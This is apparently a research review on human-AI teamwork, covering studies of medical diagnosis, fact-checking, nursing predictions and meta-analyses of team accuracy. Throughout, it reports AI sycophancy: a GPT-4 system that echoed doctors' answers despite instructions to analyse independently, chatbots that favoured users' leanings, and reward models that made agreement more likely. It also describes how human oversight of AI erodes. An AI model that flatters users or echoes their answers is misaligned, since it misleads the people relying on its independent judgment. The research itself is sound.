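Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared AI-first and doctor-first orders with 70 American doctors. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its analysis before the doctor answered. In the other, the doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and revised them. In both groups, the system could summarise where the doctor and AI agreed and differed.

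Doctors averaged 75% with ordinary resources before they used the AI, 82% with the AI as second opinion and 85% with the AI as first opinion. Both gains were statistically significant. The AI alone averaged 87%, which did not differ significantly from either group. (The abstract's figure of 90% for the AI alone is the median.)

While reading the transcripts, Everett and colleagues noticed that the AI seemed to follow the doctors' answers, although it had been told to analyse the case before considering them. They then drew 29 cases in which the AI had seen the doctor's answer first and 29 in which the AI had gone first, matched by patient. When the AI had seen the doctor's answer, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the AI had gone first, its list was compared with the initial answers of doctors in the other group, and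 it contained all three diagnoses in only 3% of cases. The lists of next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases when the AI had seen the doctor's answer and 24% when it had gone first.

The sample is small and covers only two of the six patients, and the researchers had not planned the analysis. But the larger experiment by Lopez and colleagues had a similar result. When they gave GPT-4o these doctors' notes, the share of runs with at least three shared diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

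The trial can't show how much this echoing lowered scores. The group that got the AI's opinion first scored 3 points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher, and Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The AI-first group did score significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that affect treatment most directly. Showing the AI's opinion first also carries a risk, because doctors who read it before forming a view may copy it.

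Doctors did not seem to notice the difference. In the AI-first group, 96% said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses, as did 97% in the other group, even though the AI was often repeating what those doctors had just told it.

### Does an agreeable AI leave people worse off?

An AI can favour the user's view and still mention facts the user had missed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied the net effect on people's decisions, with about 1,500 Americans and 30 tasks, including investing money, estimating taxes and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without help and others after talking to a chatbot. The default opening message to the chatbot stated the participant's leaning.

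The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap without a chatbot. If people had taken the chatbot's considerations at face value, the gap should have widened, as 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted.

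Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned from the chatbot and discounted its flattery because they were used to it. People's answers to questions with a correct solution became 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. Those who used AI at least weekly also converged more than those who used it less, as expected if experience teaches people to allow for flattery. The chatbot still gave opposing arguments, which made up 38% of the total.

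Sycophancy nevertheless reduced the effect. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to make participants feel confident in their leaning, the share of considerations supporting that leaning rose to 77%. The gap then narrowed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

Convergence is not always an improvement. Two people who give different amounts to a stranger may each be acting on their own values, so a chatbot that moves them toward the same amount has not necessarily corrected either of them. Participants became more confident that they had chosen well, but this doesn't show that their choices improved, because people can also gain confidence in a wrong answer.

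In an experiment reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and their confidence in it, and the AI then showed them another example that fitted the rule. The researchers varied how the AI chose these examples.

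| How the AI chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instructions, but told to flatter the participant | 11.8% | not stated |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

An AI instructed to confirm users' guesses might show 8-10-12 to someone who guessed "even numbers rising by two". The example is accurate, but the AI chose it because it fits the guess. Users of the default chatbot, which had no such instruction, did about as badly. They grew more confident, although 94% of them failed to find the rule.

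Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly rational person would make this mistake if they did not know how the AI picks its examples. Suppose someone thinks the rules "rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and a set like 8-10-12 is ten times as probable under the first. One such example raises their belief in "rising by two" from 50% to 91%, and a second raises it to 99%. But if the AI chose the examples to fit the person's guess, they are not evidence for either rule. A random example such as 14-4-22 would have ruled out "rising by two".

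They also prove a more general result. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ the evidence a person starts with and d₁ an example that the AI generates from the person's own guess. If people guess each rule as often as they believe it, then

Average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)

People's average belief in each rule is therefore the same after the AI's example as before it. Individuals become more confident in whatever they guessed, but the group gets no closer to the truth.

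Participants who saw examples chosen to contradict their guess found the rule about half as often as those who saw random examples. Because the contradicting examples depended on the guess, they may provide less information about the rule than a random sample does.

The two experiments seem to conflict mainly because they use different comparisons. A sycophantic adviser can be better than none and still much worse than an independent one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic AI with no AI, on tasks where the AI could offer facts and arguments. They had no chatbot that was unaware of the participant's leaning, so they can't say how much more an independent one would have helped. Batista and Griffiths compared a sycophantic AI with examples that didn't depend on the person's guess, which isolates the harm from tailoring evidence to that guess. They had no group working without an AI,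 and their task was a short, abstract puzzle in which the AI was the only source of new evidence.

### Copying learned in training

Hiding the user's answer prevents an AI from echoing it, but it doesn't help if the AI has already learned to make the same mistakes as people. Training can also create the tendency to echo users' answers.

Developers commonly train chatbots on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot to score well with the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a chatbot more likely to endorse a user's false belief. For a small amount of training,

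Change in agreement ≈ β × a × (1 − a) × G

where β is the strength of the training, a is how often the chatbot already agreed with the false belief, and G is the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for correcting ones. If raters prefer agreement, G is positive and agreement rises. The effect is strongest when the chatbot is undecided. With the same β and G, agreement rises about 13 times as much if the chatbot agreed half the time beforehand as it does if it agreed 2% of the time.

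To see how often G is positive, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions where a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot generate several responses and keep the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more responses made the chatbot more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

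To correct this, they propose subtracting points whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They prove that, with the right penalty, this is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they did not train a chatbot this way. The correction also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when the user only implies an opinion.

Sycophancy is widespread, but it does not seem to be getting worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, and models released since 2024 showed no significant trend. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one.

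Models can also learn human errors directly, when developers train them to reproduce human labels such as doctors' diagnoses. They are more likely to learn consistent errors than random ones. For example, some doctors may occasionally click the wrong box, while others consistently and wrongly call a certain type of tumour benign. With enough examples, the misclicks largely cancel out because they have no pattern that a model could learn from the scans. But a model can learn to call that type of tumour benign, and it will then agree with the doctors in the cases where they need correcting.

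Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for a simple class of models trained on imperfect labels. For a single source of labels,

Model's error = unavoidable error + the part of the labels' error that the model can represent

The unavoidable error is what would remain even with perfect labels. The model does better than its labels if it filters out more of their error than this. In one example, the labellers, who may be people or models, have the same average error of 5 in two scenarios, yet the trained model's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Comparing several labellers with each other shows how their errors differ but not the error they all share. Finding the shared error requires some labels that are known to be correct.

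A model can therefore fit its labels too closely. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* studied larger language models trained on the labels of smaller ones, and Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the gains depend on both the smaller model's accuracy and how the two models complement each other. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for some numerical prediction tasks and under certain assumptions, a stronger model beats its weaker teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. A model that reproduces its teacher's labels exactly has no guaranteed advantage. The paper also warns that training for too long makes a model fit its teacher's mistakes.

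An AI's errors may overlap less with experts' errors if it is trained on something other than their opinions. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) trained language models on institutional records and compared them with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management research pitches. The models were right on 56 pitches and the experts on 37. Only the models were right on 32, only the experts on 13, and both were wrong on 20. The excess joint error is 0.8 points, compared with about 9 in the data of Shi and colleagues. But the study covered only 89 pitches and had no comparison model trained on the experts' own ratings, so the low overlap might be due to the task rather than the training data.

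## What does agreement hide when people follow the AI?

People also copy AI systems. A person who does this gains accuracy from the AI's correct answers and loses it from the wrong ones, so their average score may hardly change. But they catch fewer of the AI's errors, and catching them is often why an organisation keeps a person involved.

### Fewer corrections at the same accuracy

Shi and colleagues compared unassisted committees with Sonnet and also collected answers from people who had help from an AI. Altogether, 416 people recruited through Prolific made 35,613 judgements on the same 3,957 items from eight datasets. They judged, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

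In one form of assistance, Sonnet gave raters up to three possible answers, with a short reason for each. The order was random and raters did not see Sonnet's confidence, so they had no direct sign of which answer it favoured. In the other, Google's Gemini broke the item into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

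The table compares the committees with the AI that provided each kind of help. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items. Shi and colleagues report the figures with a decimal, and the rounded ones are derived from them.

| | Sonnet: unassisted committee | Sonnet: committee with candidate answers | Gemini: unassisted committee | Gemini: committee with smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
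| Committee right where the AI was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Committee right where the AI was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Only the committee right | 12.7% | 7% | 13.2% | 8% |
| Both right or both wrong | 72% | 82% | 73% | 85% |
| Ceiling | 78.0% | 72% | 76.6% | 71% |

Seeing Sonnet's candidate answers barely changed the committees' overall accuracy. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, committees that saw its answers were right little more than half as often as committees that didn't. The share of items on which the committee and Sonnet were both right or both wrong rose by ten points. For yes-or-no items, that share is the rate at which the committee's final answers agreed with Sonnet's. With more options, the agreement rate is somewhat lower because two wrong answers can differ. Anyone judging the collaboration by agreement would have seen an improvement, although the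 ceiling on combined accuracy had dropped by about six points.

Some of the lost corrections concerned safety. Unassisted committees recognised 89.7% of the detailed but unsafe plans for the household robot. Committees given Sonnet's candidates recognised 81.2%, and those given Gemini's smaller questions 84.9%. With assistance, committees became more accurate on the safe plans, which partly offset these losses in the average.

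Differences between the groups of raters may explain part of this result. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study in July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned people to conditions at random. Only 11 people gave all the unassisted answers about the robot, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted conditions. Differences between the groups are unlikely to explain all of the result, because less able raters should have done worse on every kind of item, but the assisted committees did better where the AI was right.

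The other weakness is that "the AI was wrong" refers to the answer the model gave on its own, which sometimes differed from the advice raters saw. On two datasets, the model could search the web when it worked alone but not when it assisted people. On one of these, a set of factual questions, Sonnet's candidates reduced the committees' accuracy by 26.3 points, but on a dataset about bias, both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

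Raters' choices partly show how the corrections disappeared. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who picked a listed answer found the right one on the deception items, and 16% on the chatbot replies. They never saw a ranking, so they could not have been deferring to one. Sonnet's reasons for its top candidate may have been more persuasive, or the same wrong answer may have looked plausible to both Sonnet and the raters. Gemini was supposed to leave the difficult parts to people, but on cultural knowledge it filled in 96% of the smaller questions itself. In 86.5% of those sessions it left none blank, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

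In one case, a user asked a chatbot whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and raters had to pick the reply the user preferred. The two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film. All three unassisted raters correctly chose the reply with the film question. Sonnet's explanation described the question as out of place, and Gemini's filled-in answers labelled it irrelevant. All six assisted raters chose the other reply, two of them with complete confidence, while no unassisted rater went above the middle of the confidence scale. The film had presumably come up earlier in the conversation, which the raters did not see. The unassisted raters may have been partly lucky, but the assisted raters had no better grounds for being so sure.

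### Gains from correct suggestions

An earlier experiment, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used the questions in each dataset on which GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was least confident, because people seemed most likely to contribute there. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On the 122 questions that Xu and colleagues kept for testing, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%.

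The lead over the model amounts to less than one question, which is weak evidence of complementarity. The improvement also came mainly from the model's correct suggestions. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise was not statistically significant. Since the model was right on 37.7% of the questions, its correct answers account for about 6.6 of the 9.9 points gained.

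Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of overreliance. Their data support a weaker conclusion, because accuracy did not fall where the model was wrong, whereas it did in Shi and colleagues' data. This may be because the questions were so hard that people would have gotten few right without the model. The researchers did see signs of copying in individual cases. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second even when the second was right, and on tedious questions they used the suggestions instead of working through the task.

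They also tried splitting questions into smaller ones, the method Shi and colleagues later adapted. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long reading passages, lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions, and made no difference on any of the three datasets about deception. There, GPT-5-mini had divided up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but included no question about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A person could agree with all its answers about gardening and still miss the deception. The eight datasets had 122 questions in total, so each of these figures depends on only a few questions, but more data would not remove the problem in the gardening example.

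### Misleading predictions in intensive care

Most people in these experiments had no special training for the task, but nurses and nursing students assessing patients were vulnerable too. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers by the researchers who ran the experiment, describes a test with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

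The researchers compared four conditions: no AI, a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, a display of the patient's vital signs with AI annotations, and both together. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants could tell patients who were in danger from those who were not when they had no AI. A 100% loss means that they could no longer tell the two groups apart, and a larger loss means that they worried more about the patients who were not in danger.

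The AI did poorly on some cases that nurses working alone found easy. The nurses could have corrected the AI on those cases, but when they saw a misleading prediction, they misjudged the patients too. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations without a prediction had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker.

An average over all patients could conceal this. If every prediction were either as good as the best or as misleading as the worst in this experiment, AI would still improve average performance as long as fewer than about 36% were misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average could approve a system that would lead its nurses to misjudge a third of their patients. The researchers therefore recommend testing people together with the AI and reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, does poorly and fails.

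### Why people stop checking

According to AI Frontiers, the nurses were still making an effort and had not deliberately left the decision to the AI, but they could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. Seeing the prediction also seemed to change how they assessed the patient.

Someone who can't tell good advice from bad can reasonably trust an AI that is more accurate than they are. A person who is right 70% of the time can raise their score to 80% by always following an AI that is right 80% of the time. They will then agree with it in every case and never correct its mistakes. Telling them to be more sceptical would not help much, because they would reject correct advice as readily as wrong advice.

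People may also treat agreement with the AI as stronger evidence than it is. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* summarises a discussion in which the economist Alex Moehring described a study of several hundred radiologists. The radiologists did not take into account that they and the AI were often looking at the same information. A radiologist who makes this mistake counts the same evidence twice, once in their own reading of the scan and again in the AI's prediction, and becomes more certain than the evidence justifies when the two match.

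Another possible cause is that people make less effort when an answer is already on the screen. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this by paying people to classify statements as true or false, with or without an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly reduced the quality of what they found out for themselves. Reduced effort therefore explains little of their performance in this experiment.

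The participants' main mistake was relying on the AI too little. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had simply followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own information. The radiologists Moehring described also gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement.

The same person can follow an AI both too much and too little. Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a person overrules it ten times but is right to do so only once. The person rejects nine correct answers and accepts four of the AI's five errors, ending up with 87 right answers. Their final answers match the AI's 90% of the time, but raising or lowering that rate would not necessarily help, because they need to overrule the AI on different questions.

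Checking also pays off less often as AI systems improve. Suppose an AI makes an error in a share e of cases, and a careful check has a probability c of finding it. A reviewer who receives a bonus B for each error found, and for whom a check costs k in time and effort, gains from checking only if

e × c × B > k

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people checking an AI's work rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. If a check costs the reviewer the equivalent of $1 and finds half of all errors, the bonus for each error caught must exceed $20 when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, $200 at 1%, and $2,000 at 0.1%. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The remaining errors may still be expensive for the organisation, but the reviewer rarely sees one.

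What people can add may shrink at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment with GPT-4o. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division of labour would still send some statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

Agreement is an especially poor measure of whether people check the AI's answers when the AI is accurate. If an AI gets 99 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a perfect reviewer will agree with 99 of its answers, only one fewer than someone who approves everything without reading.

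### Showing the evidence without the verdict

If people tend to adopt an answer they see, an AI could help them without giving one. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers could show or hide each of these parts.

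The checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and individual people on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than people. Jain and colleagues tested whether it could still help people on those sentences by comparing ten separate groups averaging 72 participants. One group worked unassisted, and the other nine saw different parts of the checker's output.

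Showing participants the search results and selected quotations, without the checker's reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. These participants were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those without help. On sentences where the checker's hidden verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help. Where the verdict was wrong, it was 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, and the difference was not significant.

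The unassisted figures are slightly inconsistent. The checker was right on about 60% of these sentences, so 71.3% and 61.5% should give an overall figure of about 67%, not the reported 69.3%. If the reported overall figure is correct, the quotations helped less than reported on at least one of the two kinds of sentence.

Participants who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict were right on 86% of the sentences that the checker had judged correctly. On those it had judged wrongly, they did significantly worse than people without help, despite warnings in several places that the output could be misleading. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. These figures imply that participants who saw everything agreed with the checker on at least about two thirds of the sentences, and those who saw only the evidence on about 62%. Choosing the display with the highest agreement would have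 ruled out the evidence-only display, the only one that significantly improved accuracy.

Some displays seem to have had little effect. Search results without selected quotations did not help significantly when the checker was right or hurt when it was wrong. The same was true of a debate format, which showed participants one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The debate format avoided overreliance, but it put twice as much text on the screen as any other display, and participants may have ignored it.

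Quotations may work better than a verdict because they can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them, and because people have to form their own conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues found that showing people only a probability added almost nothing on the statements where the AI was uncertain. But withholding the verdict does not make the person's answer fully independent, because both the AI and the person may make the same mistake if the search misses the crucial source.

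Jain and colleagues also combined the checker's judgments with people's. They used the checker's verdict when its confidence was high and a majority vote of people otherwise. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people saw the evidence and 89.3% when they worked unassisted, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone. Similar methods gained little in the later studies by Shi and Xu. The 91.3% may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used for scoring, and some of the people who saw the evidence had practised the task in earlier rounds.

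Practice mattered a great deal. In a later round, unassisted people from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Seeing the evidence no longer gave people a significant advantage on the sentences where the checker was unsure. Seeing the checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made people significantly less accurate overall than working alone.

The experiment also did not test the evidence-only display on its own for sentences on which the checker was confident, where people may need it most. The main comparison covered sentences on which the checker was unsure, where people could at least have noticed weak or conflicting evidence. Shi and colleagues consider this form of help a promising starting point, but want researchers to test it on wrong answers that the AI gives with confidence. If the AI decides every case on which it is confident,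 no person will see those errors.

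## Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

On average, they don't. People decide better with an AI's help than without it, but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the team did worse on average than the better of the two. The same data can show both results, so whether a study reports success or failure depends on which comparison it makes.

### Two verdicts on one team

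Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. People working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. The combination did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, so it showed augmentation without complementarity.

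Gaining on the human alone takes no skill at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a person is right with probability p on yes-or-no questions and an AI with probability q. When they disagree, the person takes the AI's answer a fraction t of the time, at random. Then

Team accuracy = p + t × (q − p)

If a person defers to the AI on some share of their disagreements, chosen at random, their accuracy will on average fall between their own and the AI's. For example, a person who is right 55% of the time, working with an AI that is right 73% of the time, would score about 69% by deferring on 78% of disagreements. To beat both, people have to defer more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

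The hotel experiment offered an easy way to do this. The AI was a mock-up whose answers the researchers had set to be right on 95% of 20 ordinary reviews, 40% of five very short ones and 20% of five with many exclamation marks. One group of participants, apparently the one that scored 69%, saw a note with the AI's accuracy whenever a review was very short or had many exclamation marks. On a yes-or-no question, an answer that is wrong 80% of the time is as useful as one that is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answers on ordinary reviews and reversed them on the others would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without reading any reviews. But the notes made no significant difference on the reviews that carried them. Participants were more accurate on the ordinary reviews, where they followed the AI more.

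The same design gave a different result when the task was identifying birds in photographs. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the team 90%. The AI often confused two kinds of woodpecker that people could tell apart. Participants who saw only its predictions did worse on the woodpeckers than people without AI, but those who also saw the notes did not. Knowing that the AI was probably wrong helped when people could work out the right answer themselves. Each condition had only about 25 participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

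Researchers have often reported only the favourable comparison. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked back at eight studies in which AI explanations had improved people's decisions. In all eight, the AI would have done better alone. Three of them appear here beside the two tasks from Cabrera and colleagues:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
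| Fake hotel reviews (Cabrera and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs (Cabrera and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Fake hotel reviews (earlier study) | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Income prediction (earlier study) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition prediction (earlier study) | 46% | 75% | 74% |

### The average over hundreds of experiments

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the most recent attempt to combine the evidence. It is a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers, all on generative AI. The effect sizes are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, adjusted slightly for small samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5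 points.

The teams did better than humans alone by 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of the human and the AI by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure is based on 171 effect sizes, because only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how the AI did by itself. The other 397 can show whether people did better with the AI, but not whether the AI would have done better alone.

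The same researchers had found a similar pattern in an earlier meta-analysis of mostly older systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that had tested the human, the AI and the team, so every comparison uses the same data:

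| Team compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |
| The human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

On average, the team does better than the human and at least as well as the AI, but worse than the better of the two. This can happen because the human is better in some experiments and the AI in others. Suppose the human scores 60% and the AI 80% in one experiment, the scores are reversed in another, and the team scores 75% in both. The human and the AI each average 70%, so the team beats both averages, but in each experiment it scores 5 percentage points below whichever was better at that task.

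The comparison with the better of the two is slightly too strict when a person and an AI perform about equally well. Even if they are equally good, one will score higher by chance in any given experiment, and the analysis uses that higher score as the baseline. This probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because it matters little in the many experiments where the AI was far ahead.

In the 2024 data, the yearly average rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues saw as a possible sign of progress. The later figure of −0.35 gives no sign that the rise continued. Better AI does not by itself improve a team's result on this measure, because it also raises the score the team has to beat.

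### What predicted gains

In the 2024 analysis, the strongest predictor of whether the team beat its better member was who did better alone. On average, the team beat the human by 0.46 when the human was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Their examples are the hotel review task, where people were weaker than the AI and the team did worse than the AI alone, and the bird task, where people were stronger and the team did better than either alone.

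The third task in that experiment fits the pattern less well. People working alone classified about 90% of satellite images correctly, compared with 73% for the AI, but the AI's help made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. Part of the pattern may also have a simpler explanation than a difference in judgement. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and a person who sticks too closely to their own answers loses little if those answers are better than the AI's, but a lot if they are worse. This could explain losses when the AI is stronger, but not why teams with a stronger human did better than that human.

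The newer data support only part of this finding. In AutoAnalysis, teams beat humans alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the human was stronger (p = 0.007 for the difference). When the human is stronger, a team has to beat that human to beat the better of the two, so the encouraging 2024 result, a clear gain for teams with a stronger human, did not clearly reappear.

The type of task mattered differently in the two analyses. In the 2024 analysis, teams scored 0.27 below their better member on decision tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis, and 0.19 above on creation tasks, such as writing a text. The gain on creation tasks was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues recommended studying generative AI for creative work, where they thought people could supply the ideas and the AI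 could do the routine parts. In the 2026 data, both the AI's lead over humans and the improvement people got from its help were much larger on decision tasks than on creation tasks. Large gains over humans alone on decision tasks therefore partly reflect how far the humans were behind the AI.

Dividing the work is the most promising of the predictors, though the early evidence was very thin. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance:

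- Lee and colleagues (2021) had physical therapists correct the features that an AI used to assess patients, after which the AI made the assessment. It was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI without their input.
- Hemmer and colleagues (2023) trained an AI to predict when a person would classify an image more reliably than it could, and to pass those images on. The pair reached 84%, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
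- Lai and colleagues (2022) had people edit summaries written by an AI. The result scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 people achieved from scratch.

The average gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 data, division of labour was associated with better results compared with both the human alone (p = 0.005) and the better of the human and the AI (p = 0.031).

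### How far to trust the averages

Results vary so much between experiments that an average is a poor predictor of how any particular team will do. Real differences between experiments, rather than sampling error, account for about 94% of the variation in the 2026 comparison with the better member, and for 98% in the 2024 comparison. The team beat both members in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons from 2024 that measured accuracy on decision tasks. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the 2026 loss from 0.35 to 0.20, although it remains significant.

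The 54 experiments that tested the AI alone may not resemble the rest. Researchers might be more likely to run that test on tasks an AI can complete unaided, which would tend to make the AI baselines strong. The gain of 0.53 over humans alone may also be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

The evidence for the predictors is weaker than the evidence for the averages. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each predictor separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the significant results may be chance. Experiments that divide the work may also use different tasks or more skilled participants, so only an experiment that varied the division of labour alone could show that it causes the gain.

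Automating the review also adds errors. Vaccaro and colleagues used OpenAI models to screen 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extract the numbers. They checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 recheck another 30. Claude agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about which papers to include, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. They point out that this agreement does not establish accuracy, because models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

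Another objection is that the experiments largely neglected learning, as *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found when it reanalysed the 2024 data. The paper also cites a survey of 124 studies of human-AI decision-making, only six of which told participants whether their decisions had been right. People who never find out when the AI was wrong can hardly learn when to overrule it. The paper concludes that the poor average may reflect these designs. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release of October 2026, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, makes the stronger claim that the earlier verdict was overly pessimistic.

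The hotel reviews give this some support. Among participants who saw the notes about the AI's weak spots, accuracy rose by about 0.6 points with each review. If they averaged 69% overall and improved steadily at that rate, their accuracy would have reached about 78% by the last review, above the AI's 73%. Cabrera and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and a trend among 25 people may not replicate.

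### Teams of near-equals

Bansal and colleagues wanted to give teams a fair chance of beating both members. They reasoned that an AI far more accurate than people may already answer correctly nearly every question that people can, leaving them little to correct. They therefore chose three tasks on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. In the first two, the AI judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. It was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set, while people in pilot tests had scored 87% on beers and 85% on books. The third task was 20 questions from the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%.

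Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that had most influenced the answer. Each condition had about 100 people. On the reviews, participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

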